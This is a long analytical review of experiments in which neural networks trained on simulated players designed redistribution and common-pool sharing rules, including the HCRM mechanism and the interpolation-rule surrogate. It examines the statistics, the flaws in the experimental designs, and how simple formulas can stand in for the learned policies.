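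The alternative is to model what people want and work out what they would do to get it. Such a model can predict behaviour under rules that nobody has tried, but researchers have to infer people's aims from their choices, and several aims often fit the same choices. The rational players require no such inference because they are built on the assumption that people want only coins. Tacchetti and colleagues give the AI Economist as an example of how far such assumptions can lead from political reality. This system learned tax policies from simulated self-interested workers and arrived at marginal rates above 50 per cent for every income level and up to 80 per cent for low earners.

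Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may also behave differently to sway the final rule if they know their choices will train it. HCRM's training includes no protection against this.

The repeated passes of data collection used to develop HCRM and HCMD-zero partly resolve the paradox. When training produces a rule that exploits an error in the simulated players, the games real people play under that rule help correct the error in the next pass.

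### HCMD-zero arrives at a similar rule

HCMD-zero, the version of the method that used no hand-written opponents, started from a random redistribution rule. It went through seven passes using 414 groups, with between 42 and 101 in each pass. The study cost about $40,000. By the seventh pass, simulated votes between successive versions of the rule showed little further improvement.

HCMD-zero's final rule, which Balaguer and colleagues consider similar to HCRM, won 54.3 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule (*P* < 0.06), almost the same as HCRM's 53.8 per cent. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, so Tacchetti and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they state in their review that the rule was more popular than strong human-designed baselines. Still, two similar rules from separate training procedures had similar small leads,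 which makes it less likely that either lead was due to chance.

The agreement doesn't rule out an influence from the simulated players, however, because both projects imitated human contributions and could share an error. The rational mechanism was developed without imitated contributions, and it was quite different when endowments were unequal. The shape of the rule therefore depends on how the simulated players contribute, at least in those conditions. Real people's votes are the reason to prefer the shape that came from imitation, most clearly in the two conditions with mild inequality.

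### Training for welfare instead of votes

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) also trained a redistribution rule on selfish players, but they trained it to maximise the players' average return and did not use voting.

When a rule and its players learn at the same time, each adapts to what the other was doing a moment ago. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this problem to two pedestrians who collide because both step aside in the same direction. Their remedy, bilevel optimisation, uses nested training loops. In the inner loop, the rule stays fixed while four new players each take ten steps, shifting their contributions towards a higher return. The outer loop then adjusts the rule to raise the total return over all ten steps, and starts again with new players. The calculation includes how each payout affects what players learn later, so the adjustments favour payouts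 that lead players to learn to give, as well as payouts that reward them once they do.

The libertarian rule already makes full contribution the best choice for a selfish player, so a learned rule can raise the group's earnings further mainly by getting players to contribute fully sooner. In simulations with unequal endowments, the group earned more under the learned rule than under equal, random, libertarian or liberal egalitarian payouts.

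Balaguer and colleagues then tested the welfare-trained rule on 236 groups of people, with endowments in the ratio 10 : 5 : 4 : 3. Each group first played a game with equal sharing, then one game under each of two mechanisms in counterbalanced order. The learned rule again did better than the alternatives, as in the simulations, although the paper shows this in a plot with standard errors and reports no significance test. The data are also seriously flawed because many participants dropped out and were replaced by bots that contributed at random. The team removed the bots' choices, 39 per cent of all responses, from the analysis. But each group of four had more than one bot on average, so the remaining people were learning to play with partly random partners.

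*The Good Shepherd* doesn't describe what its learned rule pays, so it is impossible to tell whether the rule resembles HCRM. There is little reason to expect a close resemblance. Training for votes favours tail players because there are more of them to vote. Training for welfare favours them only as far as this sustains contributions, since a coin adds the same amount to total welfare whoever receives it.

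The study is modest evidence against the idea that simulated selfish players are too unlike people to be useful. Its players follow much the same principle as those behind the rational mechanism, adjusting their contributions step by step towards a higher return. They led to a rule that seems to have kept real people contributing when the goal was welfare, whereas the rational mechanism, designed to win votes, drove head players out of the fund. The rational mechanism's problem may therefore have come from combining selfish contributors with a vote in which the head player is always outnumbered.

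## The simpler rule built from a later learned policy

The 2022 article describes HCRM in words and displays it as a payout surface, but neither is enough to run a game. The description doesn't specify how many coins a player who gives 40 per cent should get, and the surface averages over the tail players. A surrogate is an explicit rule that gives every player a payout in every case, so people can play under it instead of the network.

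Neither the 2022 article nor its preprint reports people playing under a surrogate of HCRM. Largely the same researchers later took this step with a different game and a different learned policy. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to share out a common pool, wrote a one-line formula based on its observed behaviour, and tested the formula on people.

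### A pool that can run dry

In the 2022 game, the experimenters fixed the endowments and the mechanism divided the proceeds. In the 2025 game, the mechanism, or planner, sets the endowments. Four players depend on a pool of at most 200 coins, which is full at the start. Each round, the planner gives every player an endowment *e* from the pool, which can be zero. The players decide how much to contribute back, *c*, and keep the rest as earnings. Contributions grow by 40 per cent on their way back to the pool. If the planner hands out everything, the next round's pool is therefore

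*R* = 1.4 × (total contributions), up to a maximum of 200.

An empty pool never recovers. Games lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know the number.

A group can keep the pool going indefinitely by giving back 1/1.4 of what it receives, or about 71 per cent. When the pool is full, four players who do this keep a total of about 57 coins every round. In any single round, though, each would earn more by keeping everything.

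Koster and colleagues compared their planner with fixed rules of the form

*e* = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (own last contribution) / (all last contributions).

The *w* in this formula is the weight on equal sharing and is unrelated to the *w* of the 2022 game. At *w* = 1 each player gets a quarter of the pool, and at *w* = 0 players share it in proportion to the coins they contributed in the previous round. The formula uses absolute contributions, not relative ones.

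Both extremes have a flaw. Equal sharing rewards free riding, so contributions collapse. Under proportional sharing, a player who gives nothing once receives nothing in the next round, then has nothing to give, and is out for good. In Experiment 1, 40 groups played under each of four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players still receiving coins |
|---|---|---|
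| Equal (*w* = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% |

Koster and colleagues write that 65 per cent of the planner's 40 games lasted and that 55 per cent "of these" kept all four players. They probably mean 55 per cent of all 40 games, which is 22, because 55 per cent of the 26 games that lasted would be 14.3 games.

The planner learned from virtual players, as HCRM did, but it was trained to maximize the players' total earnings over the game instead of their votes. It also had a memory of earlier rounds. In Experiment 1, groups earned more under it than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules (*z* = 3.25, *P* = 0.001). Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4.

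### How the researchers read the planner

Koster and colleagues first plotted how unevenly the planner divided the pool against the pool's size. The planner divided the pool more equally when it was fuller. But a pool usually runs low when somebody has stopped giving, so the planner might be reacting to that person rather than to the pool's size.

They therefore ran games with virtual players in which they gave the planner false pool sizes, multiplying the true size by factors from 0.1 to 6 (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, supplement to the preprint). When the planner received a tenth of the true size, it behaved much like the proportional rule, and when it received an inflated size, it shared more equally. Because the researchers changed only this input, the result is good evidence that how equally the planner shares depends on the pool size itself. The deflated sizes are more informative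 because the inflated ones could exceed 200, which never occurred in training.

The planner also cut off free riders, typically withholding endowments from them for about one to five rounds and then bringing them back with a more generous one. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which punish a defection and soon return to cooperation.

Their third observation is less secure. Koster and colleagues conclude that the planner coaxes people into giving by being generous first. They base this on how each endowment related to the same player's contributions in the four rounds before and after it. Under the proportional rule, endowments follow the previous round's contribution, as the formula requires. Under the planner, the strongest link was with the contribution in the same round, which the player makes after receiving the endowment. But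 players can't give back more than they receive, and if they returned a steady fraction of whatever they got, large endowments would go with large contributions in the same round without any coaxing.

### One formula in place of the network

For the surrogate, which they call the interpolation baseline, Koster and colleagues kept the formula for the fixed rules but made the weight on equal sharing depend on the pool:

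*w* = (*R*/200)²².

The full interpolation rule is then

*e* = (*R*/200)²² × *R*/4 + [1 − (*R*/200)²²] × *R* × (own last contribution) / (all last contributions).

In the first round, when there are no past contributions, everyone gets the same.

Suppose first that three players have just contributed 50, 50 and 45 coins and the fourth nothing. The 145 coins grow to 203, which the cap reduces to 200. With the pool full, the weight *w* is 1, so each player receives 50 coins, including the free rider. The proportional rule would have given them about 69, 69, 62 and 0.

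One of the game screens in the preprint gives an example of a depleted pool. The four players each received 50 coins and gave back 14, 0, 0 and 28. These 42 coins grow to 58.8. The weight on equal sharing is 0.294²², about two trillionths, so the interpolation rule is in practice the same as the proportional rule. The player who gave 14 receives 19.6 coins, the one who gave 28 receives 39.2, and the other two receive nothing.

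The switch between the two regimes is abrupt:

| Pool | Weight on equal sharing | Endowment of a player who gave nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50.0 |
| 190 | 32.4% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 9.8% | 4.4 |
| 170 | 2.8% | 1.2 |
| 160 | 0.7% | 0.3 |

Equal sharing outweighs proportional sharing only when the pool is above about 194 coins. Players can contribute only whole coins, so anyone who receives less than one coin is out of the game for that round. A player who gave nothing receives less than one coin whenever the pool is below about 169.

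The formula can produce short exclusions, although it has no clause about punishing or forgiving. Suppose the pool is full, three players give 36 coins each and the fourth keeps all 50. The pool falls to 151.2, and the free rider's next endowment is less than a tenth of a coin. If the other three then give 40 coins each, the pool rises to 168 and the free rider gets 0.9 of a coin. If they give 45 each in the following round, the pool rises to 189 and the free rider gets 13.6 coins, after two rounds with less than one coin.

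Koster and colleagues chose the exponent by simulation. They tried 101 values, from about 0.007 to about 148. The lowest value gives nearly equal sharing at any pool size, and the highest gives proportional sharing unless the pool is almost exactly full. Virtual players earned the most with an exponent of 22. Lower exponents let excluded players back in too early, with too few coins to participate meaningfully. With an exponent of 1 and a pool of 60, a player who gave nothing would return with 4.5 coins, which would come out of the shares of the players who were refilling the pool.

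Koster and colleagues based the form of the interpolation rule on the planner, but they chose its exponent using simulated earnings rather than how closely it matched the planner's endowments. The rule is therefore more a replacement for the planner than a copy of it, and it could succeed while treating individual players quite differently from how the planner does.

### The rule against the planner

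With virtual players, the interpolation rule did about as well as the learned planner. Koster and colleagues then compared the two with the proportional rule in Experiment 2, testing each on 40 new groups of people. People earned more under the planner and the interpolation rule than under the proportional rule, and earnings didn't differ significantly between the first two. Earnings were more equal under the interpolation rule than under either of the others.

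For Experiment 3, the researchers trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games that people had played under the planner and the interpolation rule. They used these players to train a second planner, then tested it and the interpolation rule on 80 groups each. Only the planner benefited from the new data, because the interpolation rule kept the exponent of 22 that they had chosen using the older virtual players. This time groups earned more under the planner, and earnings were again more equal under the interpolation rule.

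Koster and colleagues show average earnings only in plots, but the size of the gaps can be worked out from the test statistics. Their rank-sum test in effect compares every group under one mechanism with every group under the other. The last column below converts *z* into the share of those pairs in which the group under the first mechanism earned more, ignoring ties.

| Experiment | Measure | Comparison | *z* | Pairs won |
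|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher earnings | Planner over proportional | 2.90 | 69% |
| 2 | Higher earnings | Interpolation over proportional | 2.52 | 66% |
| 2 | More equal earnings | Interpolation over proportional | 4.17 | 77% |
| 2 | More equal earnings | Interpolation over planner | 3.67 | 74% |
| 3 | Higher earnings | Second planner over interpolation | 2.35 | 61% |
| 3 | More equal earnings | Interpolation over second planner | 5.64 | 76% |

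All six differences are significant at the 5 per cent level. (Koster and colleagues report *P* < 0.01 for the second row, but a two-tailed test with *z* = 2.52 gives about 0.012.)

The tie on earnings in Experiment 2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 40 groups on each side, one mechanism has to win about 63 per cent of the pairs for the difference to be significant. The second planner won 61 per cent in Experiment 3, which was significant only because there were twice as many groups. The first planner could have had a similar lead in Experiment 2 without anyone detecting it. But the second planner had better training data and may have been stronger.

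Even so, a rule that fits in one line of arithmetic came close to a trained network on the network's own objective, and did better on equality, which neither was built to maximise. In this game, the simpler rule seems to have given up little performance for its transparency, although Tacchetti and colleagues suggest in their review that power and transparency may be fundamentally at odds.

Whether the interpolation rule or the second planner is better depends on how much one values equality. In simulations in the preprint's supplement, Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the planner's training. As they raised the penalty, earnings became more equal and total earnings fell. A planner trained with a moderate penalty might match the interpolation rule on equality, but they don't report testing one on people.

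There is less evidence on survival. In Experiment 2, more players on average were still receiving coins under the interpolation rule (*z* = 2.88) and the planner (*z* = 3.45) than under the proportional rule. Koster and colleagues plot how long the pool lasted under the interpolation rule but give no percentages. In simulation, both planners and the interpolation rule brought contributions close to the sustainable 71 per cent for most of the time all four players were active.

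These results don't cover long experience with the interpolation rule. In Experiment 4, the same groups played three games in a row, but the experiment compared only the second planner and the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

Repetition could matter for the interpolation rule because it penalizes players only mildly for giving less when the pool is nearly full. If everyone is giving 36 of their 50 coins, which keeps the pool full, and one player cuts back to 31, the pool drops to 194.6 and that player's next endowment falls from 50 to 46.3 coins. The player keeps 5 extra coins now and loses 3.7 in the next round, compared with a loss of 6.6 under the proportional rule. The lower pool also hurts everyone later on, so cutting back isn't necessarily profitable in the long run. But players who noticed how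 mild the immediate penalty is might be tempted, and three or more games would give them time to notice.

### Which manager players preferred

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated their agreement with eight statements about the "manager" that had set their endowments, using a five-point scale. Koster and colleagues found that players clearly preferred the interpolation rule to the learned planner. Players considered the rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions, and they were keener to play with it again.

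In the 2022 votes, each voter had played under two mechanisms and chose between them. In these two experiments, each player played under only one manager and rated it, so the preference is a difference between the average ratings of different people. The team also treated each player's rating as independent, which ignores the correlation within groups and makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, Experiment 3 had 320 players on each side of the comparison, and the preference appeared across several questions.

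### Told the rule, or left to find it out

A more serious problem with the ratings is that players got different information in different experiments. In Experiment 1, they had to work out the mechanism from experience, as in the 2022 study. From Experiment 2 on, they read a description of the manager's strategy before playing.

Players under the proportional rule read an exact explanation of how it worked, with an example. Players under the interpolation rule read that the manager would tend to give to everyone when the field of "flowers" (the pool) was large, "no matter how much or little they reinvested", and would favour the biggest contributors when the field was small. Players under the learned planner read only that it aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues deliberately made this last message less informative.

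The comparison was therefore between a mechanism with an explanation and a mechanism with only a statement of its goal, so it's not surprising that players found the explained one easier to understand. The explanation could also have raised the other ratings. A player who suddenly receives nothing may accept it as fair, rather than resent it, if they know that this happens to low contributors when the pool is small.

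The description may also have affected how people played. Players who know that a full pool brings everyone back have an extra reason to fill it, but they also know that a full pool protects them from the consequences of giving little, which is a reason to give less. Two more conditions would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its description. Some groups would play under the interpolation rule but read only its goal, and others would play under the planner and read a plain summary of how it usually behaves. Koster and colleagues don't report either condition.

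Some evidence suggests that the description was not the main cause of the results. The proportional rule still lost to the planner when players got a full explanation of it. The planner's lead in earnings was about as clear with descriptions (*z* = 2.90) as without them (*z* = 3.25). In Experiment 4, the researchers told players under the proportional rule that the pool would last if everyone kept 29 per cent of their endowment, and those groups still earned less than the groups under the planner. Koster and colleagues also consider the virtual players accurate predictors of how informed people would do under the interpolation rule, although these players imitated people who had read no description.

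The description was only roughly accurate. It didn't include the formula or explain what counts as a large field. A player who gave nothing would receive 4.4 flowers, not 45, from a field of 180 flowers out of 200, which many people would call large. Players knew the logic of the rule but had to learn the threshold from experience.

The combined result may be the relevant one for choosing between a formula and a network in practice, because an institution that adopted the interpolation rule would publish it, and being easy to explain is one of the rule's advantages. But we can't conclude from the ratings that players liked the rule's endowments better than the planner's, or how people would vote on HCRM if they read a description of it first.

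### What the formula leaves out

The interpolation rule uses only the size of the pool and the last round's contributions, whereas the planner could draw on the whole game so far. Koster and colleagues also trained a planner without memory and ran 40 games with it in Experiment 1. They say in the methods section that it performed similarly to the one with memory, though slightly less well, but they give no figures. A mechanism apparently doesn't need a long memory to do well in this game.

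The formula also loses the planner's ability to readmit one player while keeping another out. Under the interpolation rule, everyone who gave nothing returns at the same time, once the others have refilled the pool. In the example with the free rider, if the other three had kept giving about 71 per cent, the pool would have stayed near 151 coins and the free rider would never have returned.

The planner could also hold back part of the pool, whereas the interpolation rule always hands out all of it. This probably matters little, since the best hand-written rules in the early data also handed out everything, and the researchers stopped varying this feature.

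The preprint's supplement shows that the learned planners sometimes excluded players who had just made a sizeable contribution. The interpolation rule can't do this, which may have made it more popular, since a player who gave generously and then received nothing would have had good reason to call the manager unfair. The usual account of the planner, that it briefly shuts out free riders, leaves out these exclusions. Koster and colleagues don't explain them. The exclusions might have helped raise total earnings, or they might have been an error too minor for training to remove.

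In their discussion, Koster and colleagues write that the success of their surrogate, the interpolation rule, demonstrates that the key feature of a successful mechanism is how equality varies with available resources. This goes a little too far. The rule's success shows that this feature, added to proportional sharing, is enough to do well in this game, but not that the planner succeeded for the same reason, because two mechanisms can reach similar totals in different ways. Koster and colleagues do accept that other formulas might capture the relationship as well as theirs.

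The later paper also draws a parallel with the 2022 work, describing a mix of progressive redistribution and sanctions as the recipe that won votes in the earlier game. The resemblance is loose, because HCRM adjusts for unequal endowments by using the share each player contributes, while the interpolation rule uses the number of coins. Under the interpolation rule, when the pool is low, a player who gives all of a 10-coin endowment gets less in the next round than one who gives 20 coins out of 50. HCRM also has no pool to refill, and the interpolation rule has no equivalent of HCRM's penalty for giving less than half. Tests of the interpolation rule therefore neither support nor weaken the verbal account of HCRM.

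### Fitting a rule to what a planner does

A surrogate can also come from fitting a formula directly to a neural network's decisions. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) did this in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*. Fifty simulated people form a network, and each is the centre of a local pool shared with their neighbours. They either cooperate by contributing or defect, and they tend to copy neighbours who earn more. A learned planner divides every pool to raise average wealth.

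Oin and colleagues described each division as a weighted mix of three simple ones: equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, and everything to the person at the centre. Their first surrogate sorts pools into 14 bands by their members' average wealth and sets the three weights for each band. They fitted it on networks where everybody has four neighbours, so each pool has five members and an equal share is 20 per cent. The surrogate's shares differed from the planner's by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but by 7 points in the poorest band. Errors do the most harm in that band because people who become too poor can no longer contribute.

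The interpolation rule from the 2025 study shares equally when resources are plentiful and proportionally when they are scarce. In the network game, however, the weight on equal sharing fell from about 40 per cent in the poorest band to 4 per cent in the next one up. It rose again to around 12 per cent in some of the richest bands, but Oin and colleagues note that equal and proportional shares are hard to tell apart there because they are nearly the same. The results don't contradict each other, since one game measures resources by the pool and the other by the members' own wealth, but sharing more equally when resources are plentiful is evidently not a general principle for rules of this kind.

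Oin and colleagues' second surrogate also accounts for the central person's number of neighbours. It has 46 sets of weights, and its shares differ from the planner's by 1.3 points on average. They tested both surrogates on newly generated networks for 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of a training game. The first worked well on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours but deteriorated on the other three types. The second kept cooperation high on all four types.

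The second surrogate outlasted the planner it came from on two types of network where the planner faltered in the long run, so it can't have been reproducing the planner's behaviour there. Perhaps averaging the planner's decisions within each band removed erratic responses that did damage over time. A surrogate's low error on the planner's training games is therefore a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, which may be better or worse than the planner's.

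The planner may also resemble simple mixtures partly because of how it was trained. Early in training, Oin and colleagues had it imitate equal sharing, proportional sharing and a version of the interpolation rule with an exponent of 13. Seven of eight training runs reached a high level of cooperation when the planner imitated all three rules, but none of eight did when the interpolation rule was left out. The researchers removed the pressure to imitate halfway through training, so the planner could depart from these rules, but it had started from mixtures of the same components they later found in it.

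All the players in this study were simulated and followed a fixed copying formula whatever anyone told them, so the study can't show whether people would understand or accept either surrogate. The second surrogate is fully explicit, but a player would need a 46-row table to work out a payout.

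## Which parts of the explanation have been tested

Koster and colleagues explain HCRM as a combination of two ingredients, payment by relative contribution and a penalty for giving less than about half. This explanation could support three claims. The weakest is that a rule combining the two ingredients would pay roughly what the network pays. A stronger one is that people under such a rule would contribute, earn and vote much as they did under HCRM. The strongest is that the two ingredients are the reason HCRM won votes.

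Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. An exact copy of the payouts would produce the same results, at least while players see only payouts and no description. An approximate copy might produce different results, because an error of a coin or two can change what people give next. A rule can also get similar results with quite different payouts, as the interpolation rule may have done in the common-pool game. Even an exact copy wouldn't show which features of the policy affected the votes, because it would reproduce all of them.

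### How researchers extract rules from networks

The usual method, policy distillation, is to record what a network does in many situations and then train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, a table or a formula, to do the same. Choosing the situations is hard because people respond to what a rule pays them. A slightly different rule can lead groups into rounds that rarely occurred under the network, where the simpler model may fit poorly. A common remedy is to run the simpler model, check what the network would have done in the situations that arise, add those cases to the training data, and repeat.

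Anyone who had the trained network could avoid this problem for HCRM by comparing it with a surrogate on every possible round. The number of rounds is finite because HCRM has no memory and players give whole coins. There are 297 combinations of contributions when the endowments are (10, 2, 2, 2), 14,641 when they are equal, and 28,105 across all five conditions. Koster and colleagues give no figure for how closely their verbal description matches the payouts.

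In the 2025 common-pool study, Koster and colleagues compared the overall patterns produced by the interpolation rule and the learned planner. The two were difficult to tell apart by how unequally they divided a pool of a given size, and both mostly excluded players for short periods. The link between a player's endowments and contributions in neighbouring rounds differed subtly. These patterns come from separate games in which players made different choices, so they don't show that the two mechanisms would pay the same person the same amount. Oin and colleagues (2026) compared shares case by case in their network game. Their surrogate with the larger average error was the more robust one, so matching a policy's payouts more closely doesn't necessarily mean matching its results more closely.

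The 2025 study compares the interpolation rule with the proportional rule, which is the same rule without the dependence on pool size. Groups earned more under the interpolation rule, but the groups under each rule had also read different descriptions, so the change in the formula may not be the only cause. Koster and colleagues attribute the planner's success to four factors: sharing more equally when resources are plentiful, excluding free riders when resources are scarce, favouring people likely to replenish the pool, and keeping penalties brief. The comparison can't separate these factors because one change to the formula affects several of them at once.

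The same team also tested how its planner responded to false pool sizes. A similar test on HCRM would be harder to interpret. The network receives endowments, contributions and relative contributions as separate inputs, so a tester could enter a relative contribution of 90 per cent for a player who gave 5 of 10 coins. But no such contradiction occurred in training, so the response might mean nothing. It would be better to hold a player's contribution fixed and change the endowment and the relative contribution together.

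### What the equal-endowment votes establish

The strongest causal evidence about HCRM comes from games in which everyone had 10 coins. In those games, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules give the same payouts. HCRM won 79 of 132 votes against one and 240 of 372 against the other. Relative contributions can't explain either win, so HCRM must have won by departing from proportional payment.

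The other contests are less easy to interpret. If the usual description of HCRM is right, they differ in the following ways:

| Contest | Do the rules differ in using relative contributions? | Do they differ in departing from proportional payment? | Votes for the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRM against either rule, equal endowments | No | Yes | 319/504 (63.3%) |
| HCRM against liberal egalitarian, unequal endowments | No | Yes | 711/1,396 (50.9%) |
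| HCRM against libertarian, unequal endowments | Yes | Yes | 371/608 (61.0%) |
| Liberal egalitarian against libertarian, unequal endowments | Yes | No | None reported |

The equal-endowment votes don't show which part of the departure people liked. HCRM might have won because it paid the most generous players more, because it paid the least generous less, or because of some peculiarity that the description leaves out. The votes also don't show why people liked it, and the published accounts suggest different reasons. Tacchetti and colleagues write that withholding money "incentivized players to give at least half of their endowment", which would enlarge the fund. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in social dilemmas prefer mechanisms that can sanction free riders, which could be true even if nobody gave more.

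HCMD-zero, the similar rule from the same group, provides some evidence against the idea that the fund grew. Balaguer and colleagues report that it won slightly more votes than the liberal egalitarian rule but matched it on contributions and on the trade-off between the group's productivity and its inequality. If the lead in votes was real, it probably came from how the rule divided the fund rather than from the fund's size. However, the comparison pools several endowment conditions, and HCRM may have affected contributions differently.

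Players may also vote for a harsher rule out of self-interest. Suppose three players with 10 coins each give everything and the fourth gives 2. A rule that pays the fourth player less than a proportional share leaves more for the other three, who can outvote the fourth even if they don't care about punishment. If one player gives 10 coins and three give 2 each, the same rule benefits one voter and hurts three. Whether self-interest wins votes for a harsher rule depends on which kind of group is more common, which could be checked using the published contributions.

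Self-interest may not fully explain the votes. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues' regression on real votes includes an intercept, which measures support for HCRM among players whose payouts and group contributions were the same under both rules. The intercept was positive against the libertarian rule (*t* = 5.57) and the liberal egalitarian rule (*t* = 3.21). They call the predictors standardised, which usually includes subtracting the average and would change what the intercept measures. But if they had subtracted it, the intercept should also have been strongly positive against equal sharing, where HCRM won 66 per cent of the vote, and it was slightly negative (*t* = −0.5).

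So some players seem to have preferred HCRM even when it paid them no more. One explanation is that they approved of sanctions. Another is that the regression leaves out the coins players kept, so someone with equal payouts may still have earned more under HCRM. Koster and colleagues say that answers to the questionnaire account for some of the remaining variation, but players gave those answers after voting, so the answers may partly reflect the vote.

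### Little room for a penalty in (10, 2, 2, 2)

The departure won clearly when endowments were equal, but it did not win a majority against the liberal egalitarian rule when they were (10, 2, 2, 2). Anyone who claims that people like the penalty for low giving has to explain this difference.

Part of the answer may be that the penalty had almost nothing to act on. The liberal egalitarian rule already pays nothing to people who give nothing. A penalty for giving less than half can therefore make a difference only to contributions above zero and below half. A tail player with 2 coins has no such option, since the choices are 0, 50 and 100 per cent. In this condition, the penalty as described can only reduce the head player's payout. The options widen as the tail endowment rises:

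| Tail endowment | Contributions above zero but below half | HCRM's vote share against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43.5% |
| 4 | 1 coin | 51.8% |
| 6 | 1 or 2 coins | 58.2% |
| 8 | 1 to 3 coins | 51.1% |
| 10 | 1 to 4 coins | 64.5% |

HCRM generally did better where the penalty could apply to more of the tail players' choices, though the condition with 8 coins is an exception. We would expect this if voters liked a rule that penalised low giving among the tail players. The evidence is weak, because the head player's incentive to contribute also changes with the tail endowment, and five vote shares can't separate the two explanations.

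The loss in (10, 2, 2, 2) may also be specific to HCRM. Balaguer and colleagues report that HCMD-zero, a similar rule, won at least half of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, and they cite a plot that breaks the votes down by tail endowment. Apparently HCMD-zero either did not lose in this condition or had too few voters there for a loss to show.

### The evidence for relative contributions

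No reported human vote tests the other ingredient on its own. Its only direct support comes from the simulated tournament, where the liberal egalitarian rule narrowly beat the libertarian one. The simulated voters were designed to vote based only on relative payout.

That assumption matters most for small transfers. When two rules are otherwise level in (10, 2, 2, 2), moving one coin from the head player to a tail player gains votes only because of this assumption. If the formula counted every player's coins as it counts the head player's, the head player's loss and the tail player's gain would cancel out, and the transfer would gain no votes.

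Large transfers would still win votes under such a formula, because the head player has only one vote. But the liberal egalitarian rule doesn't necessarily produce large transfers. Selfish tail players in (10, 4, 4, 4) earn the same under both rules, so small differences could decide their votes.

The missing human comparison is therefore a vote between the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules in groups with unequal endowments. Koster and colleagues tested each rule against HCRM but report no vote between the two.

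The votes against HCRM allow an indirect comparison of the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, which Koster and colleagues don't make. Across the four unequal conditions, HCRM won 61.0 per cent of the vote against the libertarian rule but only 50.9 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one, which therefore did about 10 points better. This gap is about four standard errors if all votes were independent, and about two if everyone in a group voted alike. If relative contributions matter to voters, they should matter most in the two most unequal conditions. The gap is wider there, with HCRM winning 64.4 per cent against the libertarian rule and 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule.

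Equal endowments provide a check on this method. Both opponents are then the same rule, so any gap between HCRM's results against them is due to chance. HCRM won 59.8 per cent against one and 64.5 per cent against the other, a gap of about 5 points in the opposite direction. Chance can easily produce a gap of that size, but it is less likely to explain the 17-point gap in the most unequal conditions.

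Chess ratings use results against common opponents to predict how two players would do against each other, and the same method can predict the missing vote between the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules. The liberal egalitarian rule would win about 60 per cent of votes when endowments are unequal, and about two thirds in the two most unequal conditions. This prediction could be wrong, because people can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C by the expected margin, or at all. It is still better evidence for the appeal of relative contributions than the tournament, because it is based on votes cast by real people.

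### A surrogate with one adjustable number

To test the whole description on people, someone would have to turn it into a formula. The following candidate is an invented illustration, and nobody has shown that it matches HCRM. It makes each player's share of the fund proportional to relative contribution raised to a power *b*:

share of player *i* = (*cᵢ*/*eᵢ*)ᵇ / [(*c*₁/*e*₁)ᵇ + (*c*₂/*e*₂)ᵇ + (*c*₃/*e*₃)ᵇ + (*c*₄/*e*₄)ᵇ].

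At *b* = 1 this is the liberal egalitarian rule, and at *b* = 2 it is the squared rule from the earlier examples. Higher values favour the most generous players more strongly, and as *b* grows without limit, whoever gives the largest fraction receives the entire fund.

Suppose four players have 10 coins each and give 10, 10, 10 and 2. The fund is worth 51.2 coins.

| *b* | Payout to the low giver | Payout to each of the others | Low giver's return |
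|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 16.8 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 17.0 | 8.1 |

The low giver makes a profit of 1.2 coins on the 2 they put in at *b* = 1, but loses nearly all of the 2 coins at *b* = 3. The formula has no threshold at half the endowment, but with *b* = 3 it comes close to paying "almost nothing" for small contributions when the others give a lot. If the low giver gave 5 coins instead of 2, they would get back 2.2 coins at *b* = 3, compared with 8 at *b* = 1.

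The power rule also suggests why a harsher rule might do badly in (10, 2, 2, 2). If the tail players give everything and the head player gives half, the head player ends the round with 7.5 coins at *b* = 1 and 5.7 at *b* = 3, compared with 10 for giving nothing. A higher *b* makes partial giving much more costly for the head player, and if that player responds by giving nothing, most of the group's coins stay out of the fund. The released data should show whether head players in this condition gave less under HCRM than under the liberal egalitarian rule.

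### Fitting the power to the public data

Researchers could test whether the power rule matches HCRM's payouts without recruiting new players, because DeepMind has released the experimental data under a licence that permits reuse (CC BY 4.0). According to the published group sizes, 1,005 groups played ten rounds each under HCRM in Experiments 2 and 3, so the data should include both the contributions and the network's payouts for about 10,000 rounds.

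The formula gives a simple prediction for any two players who both contributed:

log(*yᵢ*/*yⱼ*) = *b* × log[(*cᵢ*/*eᵢ*) / (*cⱼ*/*eⱼ*)].

One would plot the left side against the logarithm on the right for every such pair. If the power rule is correct, the points will lie on a straight line through the origin with slope *b*. Because HCRM is a fixed function, any scatter beyond rounding error would be a failure of the formula, not noise in human behaviour.

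HCRM turns four raw scores into shares with the softmax function, so the logarithm on the left, of the ratio between two payouts, equals the difference between the two players' scores. The power rule amounts to assuming that each score is *b* times the logarithm of that player's own relative contribution, and the data can test that assumption directly.

It would be safer to choose the final *b* by minimising the average error in coins, because logarithms exaggerate errors in tiny payouts. The players' screens showed payouts to only one decimal place, so a payout of 0.14 would appear as 0.1. If the released payouts are rounded the same way, rounding errors for the low givers, who matter most to the description, would distort a logarithmic fit.

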